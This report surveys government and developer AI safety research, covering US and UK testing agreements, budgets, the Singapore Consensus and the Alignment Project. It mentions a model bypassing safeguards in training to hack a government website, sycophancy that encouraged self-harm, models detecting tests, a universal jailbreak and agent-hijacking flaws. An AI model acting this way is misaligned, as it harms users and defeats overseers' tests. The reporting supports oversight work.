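The bill would also rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Neither it nor any of the related bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

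The center still produces a good deal for its size. In 2026 it evaluated the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, studied how AI agents cheat on tests, and drafted guidance on measuring uplift. The draft is open for comment until February 2027. ABC News reported that in August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST's list of recent publications suggests that only assessments of particular models stopped, since general guidance was still appearing in the autumn.

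### The European Union and China

The European Commission's AI Office is more a regulator than a research body, and it buys much of its technical expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models, including biological and chemical misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

EU rules also create research work for companies. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of the most advanced models define levels of risk based on what a model can do. At least one level must describe abilities that no current model has, and developers must estimate when they might reach that level (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A developer that doesn't sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the law.

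Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. AISI and the US center lack this power. The assessments cover discrimination, individual rights and whether a model upholds "core socialist values". A national standard of April 2025 specifies how to test for 31 kinds of risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these requirements mostly concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophes.

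The Chinese government is increasingly concerned about AI catastrophes. In February 2025 its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework now includes preventing loss of control among its principles.

Institutes with government links do some of the technical work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, for example, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from the models. The nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with the social enterprise Concordia AI on a risk framework with "yellow lines" that call for stronger precautions and "red lines" that can halt further development or release.

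The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped lead the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries. Fewer than 30 percent of those countries had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, one of the areas where NIST is now trying to build a system. None of these Chinese documents sets out a national budget for safety research, so they don't show how China's spending compares with Britain's.

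### Singapore, Canada and Japan

Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The government had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. The institute works on testing, safer model design and ways of checking AI systems in use, and it has no regulatory powers. In January 2026 the government announced a plan to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research by 2030, with responsible AI as one of several priorities. Singapore also has more influence than its size would suggest through the *Singapore Consensus*, the research agenda described earlier.

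Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Some of the money goes through the research organisation CIFAR to projects that scientists propose, and some goes to the National Research Council for projects that the government requests. The institute is also one of the backers of the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI.

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a government-affiliated technology agency. The institute has concentrated on practical guides, including ones on evaluation and on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Japan's AI law of May 2025 allows the government to investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but sets no fines.

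### What the budgets leave out

These sums are tiny compared with the industry's spending. In the Lords debate on AISI's move, the peer Mike Dixon said that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion in 2026. AISI's £66 million is about 1/7,500 of that. Computer Weekly's account of the debate also gives the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, as £9.22 billion for research in every subject.

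The comparison shows the difference in scale, but the £500 billion covers far more than safety research. Safety is not a large part of public spending on AI either. UKRI's general AI strategy is worth £1.6 billion over four years, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. That averages £400 million a year, about six times AISI's budget. Companies can also match a government's contribution without spending cash. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, twice the government's funding for it.

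Budgets also omit resources that public bodies get without paying for them. AISI has priority use of more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, far more than it could buy with £66 million a year. Rules can produce research at little public cost, too. When China requires an assessment before release, the provider pays for much of the testing, so that expense doesn't appear in a government's research budget.

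Access to models can matter more than money. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards and access to its internal monitoring models. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the US center, working with OpenAI, found two new vulnerabilities that the company's engineers had at first considered useless to an attacker. Combined with a known hijacking technique, they let an attacker take over another user's AI agent about half the time. Anthropic redesigned its whole system of safeguards after government testers found a way around it. The US center did its work on a small fraction of AISI's budget.

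Governments also need experienced people to use such access. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its interim director was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The US center's leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. In October, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the White House was also planning to have three of the center's senior officials report to it. A bigger budget would help the center recruit, but would not be enough to keep a director in the job.

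### What changes a government's priorities

A change of government can redirect research quickly. President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, ending a requirement that companies share safety data on advanced systems with the government. Less than five months later, his administration gave the US AI Safety Institute a new mandate and removed "safety" from its name (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The renamed center continued to test models but gave much more attention to foreign competitors.

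Security incidents can lead governments to increase funding. Britain's extra £120 million for AISI followed several months of incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models in testing. In September 2026, for example, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days before the funding announcement, governments and companies were shutting down websites because AI had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, but the earlier incidents are a more plausible influence because officials could hardly have drawn up a budget package in two days. Britain also had an economic motive. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), which gives figures in euros that should be in pounds, describes the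 spending as part of Britain's attempt to stay relevant in AI by acting as an "honest broker" while the United States and China build the leading models.

Competition with other countries affects which models public bodies test. Since 2025, the US center's mandate has required it to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to look for back doors in the adversaries' systems. As one result, its small staff had to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone could download, in April 2026. American companies were then developing more capable models that the center could test only with their consent.

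## Where do their research priorities agree, and where do they differ?

Developers and governments largely agree on which safety problems need research, but they disagree about which problems matter most and how much risk to accept while the research is unfinished.

### The Singapore Consensus

The best evidence of agreement is *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft. A committee of eight researchers from North America, China and Singapore had prepared it from the *International AI Safety Report* and existing agendas, including those of UK AISI, NIST, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the committee tried to keep the points on which researchers broadly agreed. Some of the agreement existed from the start because the draft drew on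 the participants' own plans.

The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Others came from the British, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office and several Chinese research institutions. A second meeting in May 2026 led to the July 2026 revision. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. No contributor to either version is listed as affiliated with the US AI center.

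The revision divides safety research into four areas: risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Risk assessment covers how likely and how severe a harm could be. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and verify the result. Control covers monitoring a system in operation and stepping in when it misbehaves.

In 2025 resilience was a short section at the end of the chapter on control. Growing misuse and the progress of open-weight models strengthened the case for a separate chapter. The contributors estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months. If a closed model can find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital may have less than a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

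The revision also sorts its priorities by policy area:

- **Cyber misuse:** harder tests of what models can attack, and faster ways to patch the flaws they find.
- **Biological and chemical weapons:** uplift studies, filters for training data and worldwide screening of DNA orders.
- **Child safety:** wider use of existing tools against AI-generated abuse images. The science is fairly mature, but companies have not settled on common standards.
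- **Mental health:** measures of how readily a model endorses a user's harmful beliefs, and gradual releases modelled on clinical trials.
- **Agents:** ways to confine them, and defences against hidden instructions that hijack them.
- **Open-weight models:** tests in which researchers deliberately retrain a model to cause harm before its developer releases it.
- **Loss of control:** tests that still work when a model recognises them, and checks on the AI systems that developers use to supervise other AI systems.

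Contributing to the agenda does not commit anyone to doing the research it describes. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI researcher's participation does not bind OpenAI. The agenda has no budget or deadlines, and nobody had to give up one project to make room for another, which makes agreement easier. The 2026 contributors acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to rank the research goals.

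They also doubt that a lack of research is always the problem. Developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, including ordinary testing and monitoring. A company can support every item on the agenda and still not apply what researchers have already found.

### When experts have to rank the research

A survey can require researchers to make choices that a consensus document leaves open. In *Expert Survey*, conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so, each rating only areas in which they had expertise.

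The respondents rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. The importance score reflected how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability score reflected how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages for each area, for a maximum score of 25.

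Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest (21.25), followed by tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (20.22), tests for deception and persuasion (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of cyber abilities (19.13). Traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom, although a two-year limit puts theory at a disadvantage.

The exact order of the areas means little, because only three people rated the importance of the top one, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to about 18.4 and its rank to sixth. The finding that experts favour testing and monitoring is more reliable, because it holds across many areas. For example, the search for harmful abilities that a model hides or that nobody has yet measured scored 18.59 with 16 ratings.

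Some research looked important but too large for $10 million. Controlling access to a model and its interfaces scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Protecting a model's parameters from theft scored 4.50 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years for this security work. It is poorly suited to small university grants, but developers have to do much of it anyway to protect their property.

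The respondents agreed most about tests and monitoring, and least about how to build safety mechanisms. This may explain why developers and governments agree so easily on evaluations. Both can want a test's score while disagreeing about what to do in response to it.

### What the official agendas have in common

The table compares the research areas in each side's agendas, programmes and publications. "Not named" means only that the documents discussed so far do not mention the area. The organisation may still work on it.

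| Research area | Developers | UK | US | EU | Singapore Consensus (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Anthropic supports mandatory tests | AISI risk area | In the US center's 2025 mandate | In the Commission's 2025 contracts | Harder tests, faster patching |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Anthropic supports mandatory tests for biological risks | AISI risk area, as dual-use science | In the US center's 2025 mandate | In the Commission's 2025 contracts | Uplift studies, data filters, DNA screening |
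| Alignment and control | Human feedback was the largest group of papers | AISI has a team for each | Control, in the NSF and DARPA programme | Loss of control, in the 2025 contracts | Both |
| Interpretability | 19 of the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues counted | Not named | In the NSF and DARPA programme | Not named | A way to verify systems |
| Manipulation and emotional harm | OpenAI tests for emotional reliance | AISI risk area, as human influence | Not named | Manipulation, in the 2025 contracts | Tests for flattery, gradual releases |
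| Societal resilience | In the OpenAI Foundation's programme | AISI risk area | NIST's work on incidents | Not named | One of the four areas |
| Bias | Mostly left to universities | Outside AISI's focus | A task group in NIST's consortium | Not named | Mentioned, but not a policy area |

Developers and governments both prioritize cyberattacks and biological weapons, but for different reasons. A developer could face lawsuits and new laws if its model helps to cause an attack, while a government has to protect the public from it. They agree less on manipulation, because a manipulative product can be hard to distinguish from one that people simply enjoy using.

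An American consortium covers bias and Britain's institute does not, contrary to the usual political expectations. But the two governments may mean different things by "bias", since the Trump administration's stated concern was "ideological bias".

### Safety and ethics as separate fields

Most research on bias belongs to the field of AI ethics. AI ethics and safety researchers share an interest in responsible AI, but they compete for money and public attention. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) measured how often the two fields engage with each other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, then had a language model score each available text on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

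In 95.4 percent of the papers, safety and ethics researchers neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor combined its concerns with their own. In the remaining 163 papers, they placed the two fields' concerns side by side in 72, joined them in a common problem or method in 59, and attacked the other field's approach in 32. Ethics researchers attacked more often, in 1.48 percent of their papers compared with 0.34 percent for safety researchers.

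The scores are open to doubt. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of them by hand, and their own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the check was not fully independent. The 95.4 percent is also a poor measure of hostility, because someone who writes about making image recognition more reliable has little reason to discuss workplace discrimination.

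Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, learn what people value and write rules for AI. Among the 163 papers that broke the usual silence, about three quarters of those from each field dealt with what safety tests can prove. None of the 59 papers that combined the two fields' concerns covered resistance to attacks, a major subject in safety research. Safeguards can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Neither field is likely to notice such side effects if it tests only for its own concerns.

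### Present harms or catastrophes

Researchers who put catastrophes first argue that some harms are irreversible and that evidence about them may come too late. Bengio and colleagues took this approach in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which they narrowed to risks from the most advanced models. Partly because a United Nations panel and others were already assessing broader concerns, they dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered.

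Researchers who put present harms first argue that the victims already exist. These researchers can also measure whether a remedy works, which is impossible for a catastrophe that has not happened. Some ethics researchers add that talk of future threats distracts from the damage AI does today, or that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems lack. The last objection is much weaker now that an OpenAI model has bypassed its safeguards and hacked a government website.

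Expert opinion does not divide neatly between the two camps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated risks in their own fields, read one another's anonymous reasons and could then revise their answers. On a five-point scale of severity over the next five years, dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all averaged 3.49. Concentration of power averaged 3.47. False information, a familiar harm, scored almost as high as the possible catastrophes, at 3.44.

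The experts did not agree on an order of priorities either. When each could choose three top concerns from the 24 risks, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8 percent. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts estimated, 18 of the risks would each have at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These estimates are high partly because the survey defined a catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.35 percent or less by 2030. A bank financed the survey and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

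The same research can serve both goals, so much of the conflict is about money and staff. A filter that removes instructions for biological weapons from training data works in much the same way as one that removes images of child abuse. But a public institute cannot study every harm. AISI, for example, decided not to study bias.

### Before release or after

In July 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, and approved of proposals to exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. The argument for testing early is that some damage cannot be undone, and that a developer can change a model more freely before anyone depends on it.

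However, tests before release have missed serious problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations did not detect that a version of GPT-4o flattered users so much that it sometimes encouraged self-harm. Researchers who analysed posts in an online forum about ChatGPT found a sharp rise in discussions of emotional dependence nearly six months before major news media reported on it. No laboratory test would have shown how many people were affected or how their attachment developed over months of use.

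Newer models are also harder to test because they can often tell when someone is testing them. For this reason, the research organisation Apollo Research concluded that its tests of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Even a well-designed test shows only the minimum harm a model can do. If testers find one way to make a model help with a crime, millions of users may find something worse.

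The Singapore contributors consider research on the effects of AI in society greatly neglected. Strauss and colleagues' figures support this view for companies, since few corporate papers dealt with products in use. But studying the effects means waiting for some harm to occur. A gradual release is a reasonable compromise. The developer starts with a small group, watches for side effects and expands only if the results are good. This works for a chatbot on the company's own servers, which it can change or switch off, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

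### Open-weight models

Disagreement over open-weight models, which can be downloaded, became public in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the performance of the best American models, and technology companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison counted 235 companies among the signatories of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and noted that OpenAI joined later. Google and Meta also signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

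The signatory companies argue that openness can improve safety because many researchers can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that if everyone relied on a few closed systems, each would be a single point of failure. They admit that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, but they want protections against "real and demonstrated harms" instead of a presumption that closed models are safer.

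Amodei replied that Anthropic had never supported a ban. He agreed that open-weight models help competition and give customers more control, but rejected the claim that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted tests to determine whether open-weight models add to the risk.

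Commercial interests don't show who is right. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free competitors threaten its business. But Google and OpenAI also depend on selling such access, and they signed the letter. Other signatories, such as chip makers and cloud providers, can profit when more organisations run their own models.

The strongest argument for openness comes from ordinary software, where outsiders can find flaws and maintainers can distribute fixes. Outsiders can also find flaws in an open-weight model, but a criminal can keep using the old version. The argument that open models help defenders is more convincing for cyberattacks, where a defender can use the same model to patch software, than for biological weapons, where a vaccine still has to be tested and manufactured.

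Both positions raise the question of whether a developer can build protections that survive retraining. Filtering the training data is the most promising method so far. In one experiment, a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models with protections added after training. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model have worked less well, and a few hundred steps of hostile retraining can undo them. Few developers test their models against such retraining before release.

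The Singapore contributors do not take sides on whether developers should release models for download. They think some models could be too dangerous to release, and that keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate power.

### National security or broader safety

Security concerns give safety research funding and access to secret knowledge, but they also narrow what it studies. The US center focuses mostly on competition and adversaries, while AISI has also kept manipulation and loss of control in its programme.

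Anthropic is closer to the American position than its reputation for caution might suggest. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Misuse and misaligned models come second. To address the first danger, he proposes restricting sales of advanced chips to China and stopping the large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, neither of which is safety research. If he is right, a government might protect the public better by enforcing chip restrictions than by funding more alignment research.

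The Singapore contributors, who include employees of American and Chinese developers, warn against treating AI as a race between great powers because each side may cut corners to stay ahead. They favor research that rivals can do together, such as developing hardware that could prove a country was keeping to an AI agreement without revealing how its models work.

The two positions overlap more than this suggests. Amodei thinks testing must be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because they would threaten it too. They disagree mainly about whether the United States can first secure a lead without making cooperation harder. Concentration of power was also one of the five most severe risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey, and research meant to keep one country ahead would do little to reduce it.

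### How much to publish

Safety researchers have to publish their methods so that others can check them, but a published test can lose its value because developers may train their models to pass it. *The Singapore Consensus* therefore recommended in 2025 that testers keep their materials secure and renew them over time. AISI withholds the details of its weapons research, where the test questions themselves could help an attacker.

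Some safety research results could also speed up the development of more capable models. One respondent in O'Brien and colleagues' survey raised this concern about research on forecasting new abilities, the highest-scoring area. A method that predicts what a larger model will be able to do helps governments prepare, but it also helps a company decide whether that model is worth building.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. If a company reports that its model passed a confidential test, outsiders can't tell whether the test was difficult. One partial solution is a secure facility in which the tester never sees the model's parameters and the developer never sees the questions. Researchers know how to build such facilities, but the industry has been slow to adopt them.

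The Singapore agenda includes risk thresholds, filters for harmful training data, and incident reports among the things that companies can share with little disadvantage to themselves. Results that make a product better as well as safer are harder to share, because competitors would benefit from them too.

### Can AI systems do the alignment research?

OpenAI planned its Superalignment team in 2023 on the assumption that AI would do much of the work of making later AI safe. The main argument for this is that safety research will fall behind if AI speeds up capabilities research while people continue to do safety research without AI. People may also be unable to check the work of systems much more capable than they are.

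The objection to using AI assistants to oversee other models is that nobody has verified the assistants. A model that oversees another may share its faults, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. It may fail to notice a bad result or deliberately let it pass. The Singapore contributors also point out that better methods of supervising advanced AI can encourage companies to build systems that people cannot monitor. They warn against "safetywashing", in which developers present research as safety work when it brings no net gain in safety.

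Nine experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated iterated distillation and amplification, in which people use copies of a model to help train a stronger one and then repeat the process. They were interested but not confident, giving it 4.00 for importance and 3.22 for tractability. The ratings date from early 2025, when AI systems were much weaker research assistants.

By 2026 developers were already using their own models in safety evaluations and oversight throughout their organisations. They still have to decide how much to trust the results. Researchers are studying ways for people and weaker but better-understood models to monitor a stronger one together. Another proposal is to use AI systems that cannot act on their own and only estimate whether an agent's next step would be dangerous. According to Willison, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government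 in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

### Different jobs need different research

Some apparent disagreements between developers and governments arise because they have different jobs. Suppose a model can help someone break into a bank's computers. The developer's testers want to find as many ways as possible to get that help, so that engineers can block those methods before release. Even a success they can't repeat is useful to them. AISI wants to know how much damage a skilled attacker could do with the model, so it removes obstacles and gives the model every advantage.

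A regulator such as the EU's AI Office has different needs, because it can fine a company millions of euros and the company can be expected to hire experts to dispute the result. The office therefore needs a test that gives the same result when someone else runs it, with a threshold the company could have known in advance. Designing one requires measurement research on how much results vary between runs, how strongly they depend on the tools a model has, and which score corresponds to a real danger. The Singapore contributors recommend that testers record the exact version of the system, the conditions, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the criteria for success. Such records, which are good practice in a developer's internal tests, could decide a regulator's case.

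These differences affect what each side should fund, but they don't imply that either side cares less about safety. A developer has little use for a slow, standardised test of a model that it will replace in a few months, so public bodies will probably have to fund much of the work on tests for enforcement. Expert surveys offer public bodies limited guidance. Only one respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey reported working mainly for a government, and the survey's definition of tractability favoured measurable progress within two years, whether or not a regulator could use the result.

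## How do companies and public institutes do research together?

Companies and public institutes do research together mainly by testing models under voluntary agreements, often before release, and by pooling their resources in programmes that support outside researchers.

### From agreement to repair

Joint testing begins with an agreement about what each side will do. The US AI Safety Institute signed its first two such agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set out how the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. They also provided for joint research on how to measure the models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks.

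In one well-documented example, OpenAI worked with AISI between May and August 2025 to test GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave AISI internal guidance on its safety policies and some custom-made tools, in addition to the safeguard prototypes, unguarded models and monitoring models mentioned earlier.

Testers need a model without safeguards to see how much help an attacker could get if every protection failed. They also test the same model with its safeguards on to see how well the protections work. The policy guidance explains what the safeguards are supposed to block, so testers can tell whether a rule is missing or badly enforced.

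AISI then tried to get the models to help with biological weapons, while the US center looked for ways to hijack the agent. The center found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

The testers report such findings to the company, which has to decide how serious they are. In this case it took a working attack to convince OpenAI's engineers that the two vulnerabilities mattered, so a report that only listed them might have had no effect.

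The company also decides what to repair, since the agreements are voluntary. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's refusals on many subjects. Testers had also found several ways to mislead the model with hidden instructions. Anthropic gave both institutes access at several stages of development, which lets them check whether a repair still works in a later version. But a company can also launch a model with known weaknesses, as the complaint in the House of Lords about Fable 5 and Mythos illustrates.

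The last step is publication. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI described the work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic described it in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The AI Security Institute and NIST confirmed the collaboration and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST added that the center's research had led to concrete security improvements. The companies could choose which findings to describe, but they could hardly have invented any, because two governments knew what the testers had found.

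AISI sometimes publishes its own results. In spring 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

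This access is not guaranteed. In September 2026, when the White House was reportedly asking companies to hold back new models from British testers, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations and planned to give it to AISI later. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a late test can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

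### American agreements since 2023

The US government's first agreement with the companies covered more kinds of research than its later ones. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about managing risks with governments, universities and civil society. They also promised to prioritise research on "the societal risks that AI systems can pose", including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

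This research promise had no budget, deadline or measure of success, so nobody can say with confidence whether a company kept it. The publication record gives some reason to doubt that companies did. Strauss and colleagues found that research on bias came mostly from universities, although their count started more than three years before the promise.

The 2024 agreements were more practical. The center would get models to test and would suggest improvements, working closely with AISI. But the agreements covered capabilities and safety risks, and the announcement did not repeat the promise about bias and privacy.

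In May 2026 the center signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The agreements now emphasized national security. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and experts from other agencies can take part in the testing. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons to judge a model's answers.

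Amazon, Inflection and Meta made the 2023 commitments but do not appear in either announcement. A company that stays out of these agreements loses some free expert testing but faces no penalty.

### Thirty days of early access

The US government wanted earlier access to new models because of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic first released Mythos to only about 50 organisations, in April 2026, because a model that can find flaws in the software of banks and hospitals can also help people attack them. On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded access to about 200 organisations, President Trump signed an executive order on early access for the government.

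The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains how it should work:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may submit a model for the test. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
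3. The developer gives the government access to that model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose the partners together. These organisations can then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important systems before attackers get it.

The order has no criteria for choosing the partners. A bank or water company without early access would have to wait while others repaired their systems.

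The length of the access period was a compromise. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, reportedly phoned the president to warn that the measure would slow American companies in their race with China. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed the final version. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

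Evaluators can run tests they have already built within a month, but they may need longer to discover a new kind of flaw, show that it matters and check the repair. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 ran from May to August, and the companies' existing agreements with the US center have no stated 30-day limit. The framework is therefore most useful as an addition to those agreements, particularly since its threshold concerns only cyber abilities.

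Outsiders cannot judge the details of the White House framework for testing AI models, because the government kept them secret. On 3 August an official said the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The text was still not public on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

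In late September, Trump and technology executives signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the whole process. The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to work out standards themselves. The administration has not explained how it will check that they follow through, ABC News reported.

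### The Alignment Project

Testing agreements help with existing models. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI, pays for longer-term research on keeping future models under human control.

AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The original backers included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several private funders joined, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund and almost half of the new money.

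The first call for proposals drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the quality of the team. It invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals. Sixty projects in eight countries got grants, fewer than 8 percent of the original applications.

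Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the Alignment Project's website. The £27 million averages £450,000 per project. The fund can also provide cloud computing, credits for using AI models, and advice from AISI's alignment researchers.

The projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals, which should reduce the risk of deception. A separate component records the source and reliability of information from the web, to help the model distinguish facts from opinions.

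The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on incentives. They and their colleagues want to apply to AI systems the methods economists use to design rules for people who have private information and their own aims, such as bidders in an auction. They are particularly interested in memory, because a developer can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with a worker. They also plan to model how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time.

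Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Current optimisers produce capable models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a larger scale and try to steer training towards models that behave as intended. They will also test whether changing the model's design can speed up training and improve performance, so the project could also contribute to capability research.

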